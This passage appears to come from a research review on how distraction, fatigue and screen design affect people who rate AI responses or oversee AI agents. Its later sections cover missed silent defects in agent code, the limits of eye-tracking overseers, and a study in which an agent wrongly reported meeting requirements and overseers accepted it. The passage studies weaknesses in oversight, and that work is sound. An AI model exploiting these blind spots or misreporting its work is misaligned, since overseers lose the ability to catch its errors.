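Street and Kingstone conclude that busy people become uncertain rather than credulous. Busy people who are forced to answer make their best guess from what they know of the situation, and they usually guess that a statement is true because most people tell the truth most of the time. Police officers, however, tend to judge suspects' statements to be lies. By the same reasoning, a distracted rater who has come to expect accurate answers might accept a doubtful claim, and one who has just seen several bad answers might reject it.

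Each group had only about 40 students, though, and other evidence on the "unsure" option is mixed. In another lie-detection experiment, people who could answer "unsure" believed speakers more often than those who had to choose between truth and lie.

In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) reused the crime reports and challenged a different part of Gilbert's account. They played French versions to 74 students in Brussels, with one voice reading the true statements and another the false ones. Half the students also had to count every form of the verb *avoir* ("to have"). The false statements influenced both groups, moving judgements of the two criminals apart by 0.48 standard deviations among students who were counting and 0.57 among those who weren't, so distraction made no detectable difference.

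Counting made the students worse at remembering which statements were true, false or new, but the false statements swayed their judgements no more than everyone else's. How well the students counted also didn't predict how much the false statements influenced them.

A second experiment with 43 students was closer to the original. The text moved across the screen in green and red, and half the students searched for the digit 5. The false statements again affected both groups, by 1.35 standard deviations with the digit task and 1.00 without it. Gilbert would expect a difference in this direction, but it wasn't statistically reliable, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Students responded correctly on only about 18% of the digit trials, so many may have largely given up on that task.

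Pantazi and colleagues think the more important result is that people who could concentrate fully still used information they knew to be false, so removing distractions from the screen would not have prevented this. The researchers suggest that people later lose track of which statements were false, rather than automatically believing them while reading.

How a text presents its claims may matter too. Pantazi and colleagues found that people mistook false statements in a connected story for true ones more often than the reverse, even when the story contained equal numbers of each. They did not find this bias when they showed people statements one at a time, each labelled "true" or "false". The list experiment differed in other ways, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to lists or stories, so this comparison is only suggestive. But most chatbot answers are more like the story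 than the list, because each claim supports the next.

Prior knowledge also limits Gilbert's theory. *You don’t have to believe* tested the theory in four experiments and found evidence of automatic belief for claims that people knew little about, such as "toothpaste contains sulfur", but not for claims they could check against strong knowledge, such as "soft soap is edible". A distracted rater may therefore dismiss an absurd claim at once but miss a plausible mistake about an unfamiliar medicine.

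*Believe It or Not* found another exception, as interruptions made people forget that a statement was false only when they could infer little from its falsehood. People who learn that someone is not liberal can remember that the person is probably conservative, whereas learning that someone does not walk barefoot to work gives them almost nothing to remember. Likewise, a rater who knows the right date is in a better position to remember the error than one who knows only that the date given is wrong.

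Distracted people seem to answer "true" more often when they have to choose, but guessing explains this at least as well as automatic belief does. Of the materials used in this research, the crime reports are the most similar to the long texts that raters read.

### Failing to think of objections

Readers often argue silently with what they read, and distraction can interrupt this. In 1964 Festinger and Maccoby found that a speech attacking college fraternities persuaded fraternity members more when an unrelated film accompanied it. The researchers thought the film had kept the members from thinking of counterarguments.

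If that is right, distraction should not help every message. A good argument prompts agreement as well as objections, and a distracted listener will have fewer thoughts of either kind. In 1976 Petty, Wells and Brock tested this with a visual distraction. Students listened to a message arguing for higher tuition fees while they recorded where an X flashed on a screen. The X flashed more often for some students than for others. The message had two versions, one with arguments that were easy to rebut and one with arguments that were hard to rebut.

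More distraction made the weak message more persuasive and the strong one less persuasive. In a second experiment, the messages took a position that students didn't oppose. Distraction led students to raise fewer objections to the weak message and have fewer favourable thoughts about the strong one, and their opinions became more favourable to the weak message and less favourable to the strong one. Effort alone can't easily explain these results. If people valued a message more just because they had worked hard to follow it, distraction should have made both messages more persuasive.

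Distraction may narrow the gap a rater perceives between good and bad responses. Suppose the difference between a rater's impressions of two responses is normally distributed, with an average of one standard deviation in favour of the better one. The rater will choose the better response 84% of the time. If distraction halves the average difference and leaves the spread unchanged, that falls to 69%. The rater's average score for single responses might hardly change, because weak responses would gain about as much as strong ones lost.

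Missed content could also narrow the gap, since a rater who doesn't take in an argument can't admire it or object to it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking distracted raters what a bad response had argued. Raters who remember the argument accurately but didn't notice its flaws have probably failed to think of objections, while those who can't remember it may have missed it.

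Later research on media multitasking has had mixed results. In the review of 49 studies, multitasking made people more open to persuasion but harmed cognitive outcomes. Researchers would expect this if people would otherwise have argued with most of the messages. But *A Meta-Analysis into Multiscreening and Advertising Effectiveness* (2019) found that using several screens had no overall effect on emotional responses to advertisements, and the results varied with the medium, the advertisement and the research method.

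Neither result shows whether Petty and colleagues were right. They predicted opposite effects for strong and weak arguments, so an average over many advertisements can be positive, negative or zero depending on how many of each it contains. However, the 2019 analysis lists resistance to the message, along with attention and enjoyment, among the reasons multiscreening affects memory and persuasion.

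When people can't think arguments through, they may rely on something easier. In a later persuasion experiment, distracted people based their attitudes more on how they felt at the time. A rater irritated by a flashing banner might mistake that irritation for dislike of the response. Others might rely on a confident tone, or on headings and bullet points. In the same experiment, when people had more time to think about the message, distraction no longer changed how much the quality of the arguments mattered.

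The students in the 1976 experiments heard connected arguments rather than isolated claims, so their task was closer to rating AI outputs than most laboratory tasks are. But they couldn't go back over a sentence, and they judged one message at a time. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether distraction narrows the gap in judged quality between two long written responses.

### Looking longer at one option

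People tend to choose what they have looked at most. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) proposed an explanation now known as the attentional drift-diffusion model. They tested it by tracking the eyes of people choosing between two items, such as snacks.

In the model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better and chooses when the total reaches a boundary. The value of the option they aren't looking at counts for less, which shifts the drift of the evidence towards the one they are looking at. If the options have values r₁ and r₂, the average drift towards the first option is d(r₁ − θr₂) while the person looks at it and d(θr₁ − r₂) while they look at the second. The constant d sets the speed of the drift, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the option the person isn't looking at.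 If θ is 1, gaze has no effect.

When both options have the same value r, and the person spends a share g of the time looking at the first, the mean drift is

v = d·r·(1 − θ)(2g − 1)

Suppose d·r is 1, θ is 0.3 and the first option gets 55% of the gaze. The drift is then 1 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. With boundaries at +1 and −1 and noise of unit variance, the probability of choosing the first option is

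P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.14)) ≈ 0.535

So the person chooses it about 53.5% of the time instead of 50%. This calculation treats the drift as constant, but in the full model the drift changes each time the eyes move.

A small bias in gaze can also cancel a small difference in quality. If the second option is worth 10% more and the person spends equal time looking at each, they choose it about 53% of the time. If they spend 55% of that time looking at the first option, the choice is almost even. When one option is much better, the same bias has little effect on the choice.

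Only a fairly large distraction would unbalance gaze this much. If a rater normally spends 30 seconds on each response, they would have to lose about five and a half seconds from one, and not make up the time, for the other to get 55% of the viewing time. A single glance at a badge is too short. Opening a message might take long enough, if the rater then skipped the rest of the paragraph.

The direction of the effect depends on whether the options are attractive. If both have negative value, the drift reverses and looking longer at one makes people less likely to choose it. Armel and Rangel similarly found in 2008 that people offered more for appealing items the longer they considered them, but less for unappealing ones. A rater who is looking for mistakes may treat each one as a reason to reject the response, so reading it for longer could make the rater less likely to choose it. Nobody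 knows which version of the model would fit raters better, or whether the same rater switches between them.

It is also hard to tell whether looking at an option causes people to choose it. People look more and more at an option in the moments before they choose it, perhaps because they already prefer it. In another model, people look at options to gather information, and should look most at those that seem good but remain uncertain. In either case, gaze and choice would be correlated even if an accidental glance had little influence on the choice.

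Brain recordings are consistent with the idea that gaze affects choice, but they don't fully settle the question. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that people were more likely to choose an option the more they looked at it. It also reports that gaze amplified signals of accumulated value in the pre-supplementary motor area and, less consistently, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

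Experiments that change what stands out give more direct evidence of a cause. *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in which people chose between foods that differed in how visually conspicuous they were. When people had to decide very quickly, salience influenced their choices more than their own preferences did. The bias was stronger when people were under cognitive load and when they had no strong preference. A rater choosing in a hurry between two similar responses is in roughly that position, although reading a response takes longer than the fraction of a second needed to recognise a favourite snack.

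In 2015 Pärnamets and colleagues claimed that an experimenter could steer people's moral decisions by choosing when to ask for them. Participants considered questions such as whether murder can ever be justified, with two possible answers on a screen. The computer secretly picked one answer as the target, tracked participants' eyes, and asked for a decision once they had looked at the target for long enough. They chose the target about 58% of the time.

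Newell and Le Pelley tested the method again in 2018. They found that the timing of the prompt had a small effect on people's answers when they judged images that contained no useful information, but found no such effect on complex moral questions. They concluded that a small bias in perceptual guesses did not extend to harder judgements.

Even the original result doesn't show that looking at an answer made people prefer it. Their leanings may have shifted back and forth as they thought, and their eyes may have followed, so that the computer interrupted them when they happened to favour the target. A task timer could also interrupt a rater at such a moment, but it runs out regardless of where the rater is looking, so it should add random errors rather than consistently favour one response.

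Long texts raise further problems for the model. Someone choosing between snacks can still see one in their peripheral vision while looking at the other, and NOMIS Foundation's *Peripheral visual information affects choice* (2023) describes evidence that this helps people choose well. It suggests that people may be easier to influence when pages show one item at a time. A rater reading one response can't read the other in peripheral vision, even when it is on the screen, and has to rely on memory. If this reduced θ to zero in the example above, the response with 55% of the gaze would be chosen 55% of the time.

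Reading time also depends on length. If one response is 22% longer than the other and the rater reads every word of both at the same speed, the longer one gets 55% of the gaze even without distraction. The model would then predict a slight preference for longer answers, but raters might prefer them anyway because they contain more information.

In the PreferRead data, raters returned most often to the response they went on to choose. This fits the model, but it would also fit if raters were making a final check on a decision they had already made. To test the model on long texts, researchers would need to change how long raters look at one of two equally good responses without changing how much of it they read.

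## Multitasking, screen layout and label quality among working labelers

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the distraction and its timing, but people who label data for a living choose many of their own distractions. Records of their work cover far more people than any laboratory study. However, because the distractions weren't randomly assigned, it is harder to tell whether they caused the errors.

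### How often labelers leave the task

Gould, Cox and Brumby (2013) had 22 people copy values from mock prescriptions into an online form for about half an hour. They told participants that it was essential to stay on the page and that leaving would reduce their pay, but thirteen left anyway. Across the whole group, the median number of departures was six. One person left 86 times, and the average absence lasted 16 seconds. The software could not record what people did while they were away, and the researchers did not report whether the absences affected the work.

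*Monotasking or multitasking* (Lascau, Gould and colleagues, 2019), a later study by the same researchers, found that workers on Mechanical Turk switched tasks about every five minutes and were willing to switch in the middle of a task. There were signs that workers who switched more performed worse. The researchers also tried encouraging workers to stay focused after the software detected a switch, and workers then switched less often. The study's summary reports no gain in accuracy. Less switching doesn't guarantee one, because workers can daydream without leaving the page, and checking for new tasks between items may take only a few seconds.

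Lascau and colleagues asked experienced Mechanical Turk workers about their habits and logged how often they left the questionnaire. The 303 people in the analysis left 7.5 times on average, for 28 seconds at a time, and the longest absence was eleven and a half minutes. Many (217) complained of getting distracted while working. Those who said they liked multitasking stayed away slightly longer, but the correlation was only 0.14, so asking raters about their preferences would reveal little about how long they leave the page. The researchers did not measure accuracy on a labeling task. They also excluded 14 people who gave contradictory answers, and those people may have been among the most distracted.

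Much of this switching was part of the job. One worker used three quarters of a screen for the current task and a fifth for a program that kept searching for new ones. Others recommended buying a second monitor. Williams, Mark and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 full-time workers and concluded that tools like these break up the work by making it easier to switch.

Waiting can also lead people to switch tasks. In *Now Check Your Input*, a laboratory experiment on data entry, Gould, Cox and colleagues made people pause before confirming what they had typed. Brief pauses encouraged people to check their entries, but longer ones encouraged switching to something else. A rating tool that disables the submit button to encourage careful reading could therefore lead labelers to switch tasks instead if the delay is too long.

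Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), so these figures come from a workplace that no longer exists. Today's raters may switch more or less often, especially if their employer uses time-tracking software. But those who wait unpaid for tasks to appear still have a reason to keep a second window open.

### Task switching at Bing

The largest body of evidence comes from Microsoft, which pays people to judge Bing search results and do other small tasks. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 300 million of these tasks, completed by over 100,000 people. Microsoft's platform divides the work into "applications", each with its own kind of label, interface or language. Raters worked on an average of 2.14 applications a day, and 28% kept to one. More than half worked on several within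 twelve minutes.

Raters' accuracy on gold items fell by about 0.3% for each additional application they worked on in a day. If that figure is in percentage points, a rater with the average number of applications would score about a third of a point lower than one who worked on only one, and a rater with ten would score 2.7 points lower. Thomas and colleagues call the effects of task switching small.

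Agreement with other raters fell by only 0.06% per application. Some of the difference is to be expected, because the other raters make mistakes too. Suppose there are two possible labels and a colleague is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If a rater's accuracy is p, the two will agree with probability

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

A 0.3-point drop in accuracy would then reduce agreement by 0.18 points. That is still three times the observed drop in agreement, perhaps because gold items differ from ordinary ones.

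These findings do not show that switching caused the errors. The platform can block raters from an application when their accuracy or agreement falls too low. A rater who does badly in the morning may therefore have to find other work in the afternoon, and the day's record will show two applications and poor accuracy even though the poor work came before the switch. Thomas and colleagues found that raters who tried more applications lost access to more of them, about one for every five attempted. They also suggest that people may switch because they feel they are performing badly, or that inattentive people may switch more.

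Learning could produce the same pattern. A rater who starts a new application has to learn its rules and will probably make more mistakes at first, even without distractions. Gold items also vary between applications, so people who try many may get harder ones. However, skilled raters may find it easier to keep access to several applications, which would hide some of the harm from switching. The correlation could therefore be larger or smaller than the true effect.

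The number of applications is also a crude measure of distraction. A rater who works on one application before lunch and another afterwards gets the same count as one who alternates every minute, although the impairment found in laboratory studies of switching would mostly affect the second rater. A rater who works on a single application while following a group chat gets the lowest possible count. The large number of tasks makes chance an unlikely explanation for the correlation, but it doesn't solve these problems.

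### Multitasking during surveys

Most studies have found that people who do other things while answering a telephone survey give answers no worse than those of people who don't. For *Predictors of Multitasking and its Impact on Data Quality* (2018), Aizpurua, Park and colleagues asked 2,132 adults about healthcare and then about what else they had been doing during the call. Just over half had been doing something else, most often watching television.

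The researchers compared five signs of careless answering. They counted how often people said "don't know" or refused to answer, gave round numbers, or chose one of the last options in a list. They also measured how much people varied their answers to a series of similar questions, and how long the interview took. Multitaskers hardly differed from the others on any of these. Both groups averaged 0.55 "don't know" answers or refusals to 37 questions, and their interviews lasted 19.9 minutes on average.

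The sample was large enough to make this finding convincing for what the study measured. By a standard calculation, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.09 in the average number of "don't know" answers and refusals. But these indicators detect shortcuts, and a person can make a mistake without taking one. Someone who mishears a question and confidently answers a different one looks like a careful respondent. The survey contained no knowledge questions, so there were no right answers to check responses against.

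Largely the same team interviewed 1,006 adults about education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) for a second survey, *Investigating Respondent Multitasking and Distraction Using Self-reports and Interviewers' Observations* (Aizpurua, Heiden and colleagues, 2018). Multitasking again made no detectable difference to the indirect indicators. But this survey also tested whether people knew what STEM education is, and 38.5% of those who had done nothing else during the interview answered correctly, compared with 28.4% of multitaskers.

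The ten-point gap is the clearest sign of lost accuracy in these surveys, but multitasking may not have caused it. People who have never heard of STEM can't define it however carefully they listen, and less educated people were more likely to multitask. After adjustment for differences between respondents, multitaskers still had 29% lower odds of a correct answer (95% confidence interval, 3% to 48% lower). A single question about prior knowledge is also a poor test of how well people take in what they have just heard.

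The interviewers' records of whether each person seemed distracted did not predict correct answers. But the interviewers relied mostly on background noise, such as wind or barking dogs, which is a poor indication of where a person's attention was. In earlier studies, Kennedy reported in 2010 that people who were eating or drinking had trouble understanding questions, and Lavrakas and colleagues found that multitaskers gave more answers with no real content.

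A company that monitors raters only by completion times and repeated answers could miss the harm from multitasking, as the surveys without knowledge questions did. A rater who overlooks a false claim while half-watching television may take the usual time and vary their labels normally. Raters also do harder work than most survey respondents, who mainly report their own opinions and behaviour, so finding no effect in surveys is weak evidence that multitasking is harmless in rating.

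### The green page and the left side of the screen

At Bing, raters sometimes compare two pages of search results side by side. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained people two pages that differed only in background colour. One was white and the other was a neon green that made the text hard to read. Of the half who saw the green page on the left, 32% said they preferred it, compared with 21% of the half who saw it on the right.

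Position must have decided the choice for some of these people. Suppose a share G would choose the green page wherever it was, L would always choose the left-hand page, and R would always choose the right-hand one. Then

G + L = 0.32

G + R = 0.21

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L − R = 0.11, so at least 11% of people would have chosen the left-hand page regardless of its colour. Taste or careless clicking could explain the other votes for green.

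This is an extreme case of a poor screen, but it doesn't test visual distraction, because the green background was part of what people were judging, whereas a banner beside a chatbot response is irrelevant to the response's quality. The experiment also didn't compare two pages that were both easy to read, so it doesn't show whether the green made people rely more on position. A large majority chose the white page in either position, even though the green one was conspicuous.

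Experienced raters showed much less bias. Thomas and colleagues collected over 50,000 choices on about 5,000 pairs of result pages, showing each pair five times in each arrangement. Appearing on the left increased a page's share of the preferences by about 2%. This seems to be a relative figure, since they also describe the green page's advantage as 51%. If so, the left-hand page won about 50.5% of the choices and the right-hand page 49.5%. De Langis and colleagues found no bias in the PreferRead dataset, but its 3,000 judgements are too few to reliably detect one this small.

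Companies can cancel this position bias on average by showing each response equally often on both sides, as Thomas and colleagues recommend, but some individual labels will still be wrong. If distraction makes people more likely to choose by position, balancing the sides will keep the extra errors from showing in the averages, and the company will notice only that its raters agree less.

### A new interface for comparing summaries

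Agreement fell when Google researchers replaced a rating screen. Gooding and colleagues worked with six trained, in-house raters who had spent at least six months judging summaries of articles. With the old interface, the raters chose the best of five summaries. In interviews, they asked for more readable text and a way to highlight words. The researchers built a new screen that highlighted every occurrence of a selected word in the article and the summaries.

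They measured agreement with *kappa*, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa between pairs of raters fell from 0.59 with the old screen to 0.46 with the new one. If raters chose each of the five summaries equally often, two of them would agree by chance 20% of the time. In that case, two raters would have chosen the same best summary about 67% of the time with the old screen and about 57% with the new one.

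The new screen can't explain all of the fall in kappa, because the task changed at the same time. Raters now picked and ranked as many good summaries as they liked, which takes more thought than choosing one. They also had six months of practice on the old screen and none on the new one. Kappa recovered to 0.52 in the last 100 items, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the fall. The researchers used two batches of 500 articles, so the second batch may also have been harder. Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the screen and the task.

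The raters' use of highlighting also doesn't establish whether it distracted them. One rater never highlighted a word, and their average agreement with the others rose slightly, from 0.44 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. Another highlighted 509 words, and their agreement fell from 0.58 to 0.48. But the rater who never highlighted had agreed least with the others on the old screen, so their score had less room to fall. With six people, such comparisons can only suggest what to test next.

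All six raters said the highlighting was useful, including the one who never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a new tool to please their employer. Raters might play down distractions for the same reason, particularly ones they chose themselves.

### Fatigue and effort

Thomas and colleagues found that Bing's raters also scored web pages differently as a session went on. A session ended when a rater took a break of more than an hour. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 1.09 points per hour, and successive scores became more alike. Raters spent 0.16 seconds less on each label than on the one before.

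Thomas and colleagues think that tired raters found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check it. Practice could also have made raters faster and more consistent, but it doesn't obviously explain why they became more generous. The design of the rating form may have made good scores easier to click. The researchers did not track accuracy on gold items through a session, so the higher scores could mean that raters became more lenient, became worse at telling good pages from bad ones, or both.

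Scores rose during sessions in the working day but fell during sessions at night, so working longer did not always make raters more lenient. Average scores ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean in the early hours to 2.7 points above it during the day. The raters were trained and audited, and Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training and more pressure to work fast.

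Differences between people were larger still. A strict rater at the 25th percentile and a lenient one at the 75th differed by 13 points. A distraction effect of one or two points would be hard to detect unless researchers compared the same people with and without the distraction.

The randomised experiment in *Bias in the Loop* gives better evidence on what people do when careful work takes more effort. The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions about companies' emissions themselves and planted errors in them. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

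People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggested figures, both wrong and correct. In signal detection terms, this looks mainly like a higher criterion for rejecting. Their accuracy averaged 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to enter a correction, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

Accuracy could stay the same because the two changes offset each other. The score covered seven suggestions per person, four wrong and three right, so catching 6% fewer of the wrong ones would lower it exactly as much as rejecting 8% fewer of the right ones would raise it. For an overseer, missing an error may do far more harm than checking a correct answer twice.

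The type of error affected whether people caught it much more than the extra work did. People caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that contradicted the definitions in the instructions.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no consistent difference. The researchers suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. But Yin, Chen and Sun found that in Mechanical Turk sessions that mixed different types of task, occasional bonuses improved performance on the tasks that carried them. Bonuses may help when workers could try harder, but they can't make up for a lack of knowledge.

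### The influence of earlier items

A rater's earlier judgements can also influence later ones, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. At Bing, people whose first label in a session was "perfect" used that label 47% more often afterwards, and those who started with "bad" used "bad" 9% more often.

A rater's second label was the most likely to match their first, and the tendency faded until it disappeared some time after the tenth label. Some of the matching must come from differences between raters, because a lenient person is more likely to give high scores both at first and later. But leniency alone should make the match equally strong throughout the session. Since the platform showed pages in random order, the fading is better evidence of anchoring than the overall match is.

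Two experiments with objective answers found much smaller order effects. In *Bias in the Loop*, the first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all incorrect for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well they judged the next seven.

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested 713 people on blurred photographs. An AI model had supposedly drawn a box around the face in each picture, and people had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%. The researchers scored people by how much of the true face area their final box covered.

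The average score was 75% or 76% regardless of the order. People who saw more errors early were slightly less inclined to keep wrong boxes on difficult pictures. Their final boxes overlapped these wrong boxes by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. In the second experiment, people completed one session, heard that the model had been updated, then completed another. The quality of the first session made almost no difference to the second, in which all groups averaged 78%.

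Earlier work by Nourani and colleagues found that people who first saw an AI system succeed later relied on it too much. Their participants chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system, which may explain the different result. The kind of judgement probably matters too, because raters have more reason to use earlier items as a guide when the categories are vague, as with "good" and "excellent" web pages, than when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a box surrounds a face. Choosing between two chatbot responses can be like either task, depending on whether one contains a clear mistake.

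## Attention and missed errors in the oversight of AI agents

Someone who oversees an AI agent usually checks one piece of work without knowing whether it contains a mistake. The agent may have taken dozens of steps, such as opening files, running programs and visiting websites, and it leaves a written record of them called a *trace*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseers of earlier AI systems mostly judged a single prediction or score, whereas agents produce actions and text faster than anyone can review them.

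Oversight also happens in stages. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits for the agent beforehand, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. An overseer distracted while watching could miss the chance to stop a mistake, but a distraction during the final review may only cause a delay. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, of whom 59% found it very or extremely demanding to review code they hadn't written, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents.

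Errors may also be rare, which makes them harder to catch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that labelers missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were uncommon. They seem mainly to have required stronger evidence before reporting a target (a higher criterion, in signal detection terms). In one of its studies, individual labelers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items contained one.

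Adding more people didn't help in that case. If each of three people independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote misses

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

or about 65% of them.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing points them out. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks participants had to run. In the remaining two, it had a visible defect that failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

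In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they resolved 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round. They checked beyond the required minimum in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 54% of cases in the second round, up from 31%, mostly because they chose better checks and understood the results. One participant took the first results as a sign that "there might be a trap". Some of the gain may therefore reflect suspicion rather than better judgement, and separating the two would require knowing how often people altered correct code.

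People were rarely aware of what they had missed. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve a silent defect (79%). Average confidence barely changed after they saw their first results, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because someone who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

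Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Anyone who finds a defect then needs time to repair it and test the repair, so this difference doesn't show that slowing down would help people catch defects.

Participants resolved 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, so the overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Two-thirds of the tasks started with faulty code. A working developer whose agent makes mistakes less often than that may miss a larger share of them.

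A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success makes people less careful.

### What eye movements reveal about checking

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. Across the whole group, they made fewer fixations per minute on tasks where they resolved the silent defect than on tasks where they missed it (147 versus 167), and their eyes made shorter jumps. But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. After adjustment for time on task and other factors, the link between fixation rate and success was too uncertain for fixation rate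 to serve as an alarm for inattentive overseers. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish successes from misses either.

The reversal is less surprising because fixation counts can change for many reasons. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) notes that a high count may mean someone is exploring more of the material, while mental effort can lower the count by concentrating the gaze on fewer places. Typing is also a poor sign of engagement. On tasks where people resolved a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, so software that treats typing as attention could penalise careful overseers.

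Measuring where people look may be more useful than measuring how their eyes move in general. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes dividing code into regions and adding up how long a reviewer's eyes rest on each. This could show that an overseer never looked at a faulty line, but not whether someone who did look understood it.

Errors don't necessarily attract attention. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) taught people to sort shapes into two types, then showed them pairs of shapes with labels they were asked to imagine came from an AI. The shapes in each pair flickered in quick succession, and people said which had flickered first. According to the theory behind the test, people are more likely to pick the shape they pay more attention to.

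When one label was right and the other wrong, the wrongly labelled shape received 50% of the attention (uncertainty range 49% to 51%). Weak evidence suggested that wrong labels slightly reduced people's overall capacity for attention, but the size of the reduction didn't predict how well they judged the labels. Although shapes are much simpler than code, the result is another reason to doubt that an attention tracker can detect when someone has noticed a mistake. An eye tracker is better suited to detecting when an overseer has looked away or skipped a file.

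### Making an agent's work easier to check

If overseers miss errors because traces are too long, a better display should help them find more of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

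In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The program prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

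The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. People correctly judged 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

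The researchers then linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and compared this new display with the old one. In the third study, each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, or 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference came from the right answers, of which people accepted 22 with the old display and all 24 with the new one.

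When people did find an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Green ticks beside requirements may have contributed, because the display repeated the agent's account even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. With only 12 people, the study was too small to rule out a moderate gain or loss in accuracy, but it shows why an overseer's speed and confidence are poor substitutes for counting the errors they catch.

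### Waiting for an agent

An overseer may have nothing finished to check while an agent is running. In *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), people who used AI to write code described turning to other tabs or papers during delays, and one did so "nearly all the time". When output came very fast, some said they tried to keep up without really processing the code, while others waited for it to finish before reading.

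Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested Sidecar, a chat panel beside an AI agent's own chat that lists decisions the agent has made and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people built small web applications or made videos, once with Sidecar and once without. The typical wait for the agent was a little over a minute. People left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 waits with it. They were away for 35% of the waiting time without Sidecar and 13% with it.

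They also reported less fragmented attention, with a median rating of 3 out of 7 instead of 6. But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5, partly because they had to interpret Sidecar's suggestions and relate them to the agent's work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports similar extra mental effort when AI helps people understand code, because they have to compare its output with their own understanding. If the central bottleneck applies here, people can't make these comparisons while deciding something else.

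Pu and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people caught. Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still running, but many also paid more attention to it than to the code in the main chat. Time away from the tab is an imperfect measure of distraction. One participant kept the agent on the screen while using a phone, and another user said in an earlier interview that they had missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

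People who leave the tab may still be unable to concentrate on something else. Participants kept checking on the agent during their other tasks because it could finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. Pu and colleagues call this *divided monitoring*. In most laboratory studies of interruptions, by contrast, the main task pauses until people return to it.

### Several agents at once

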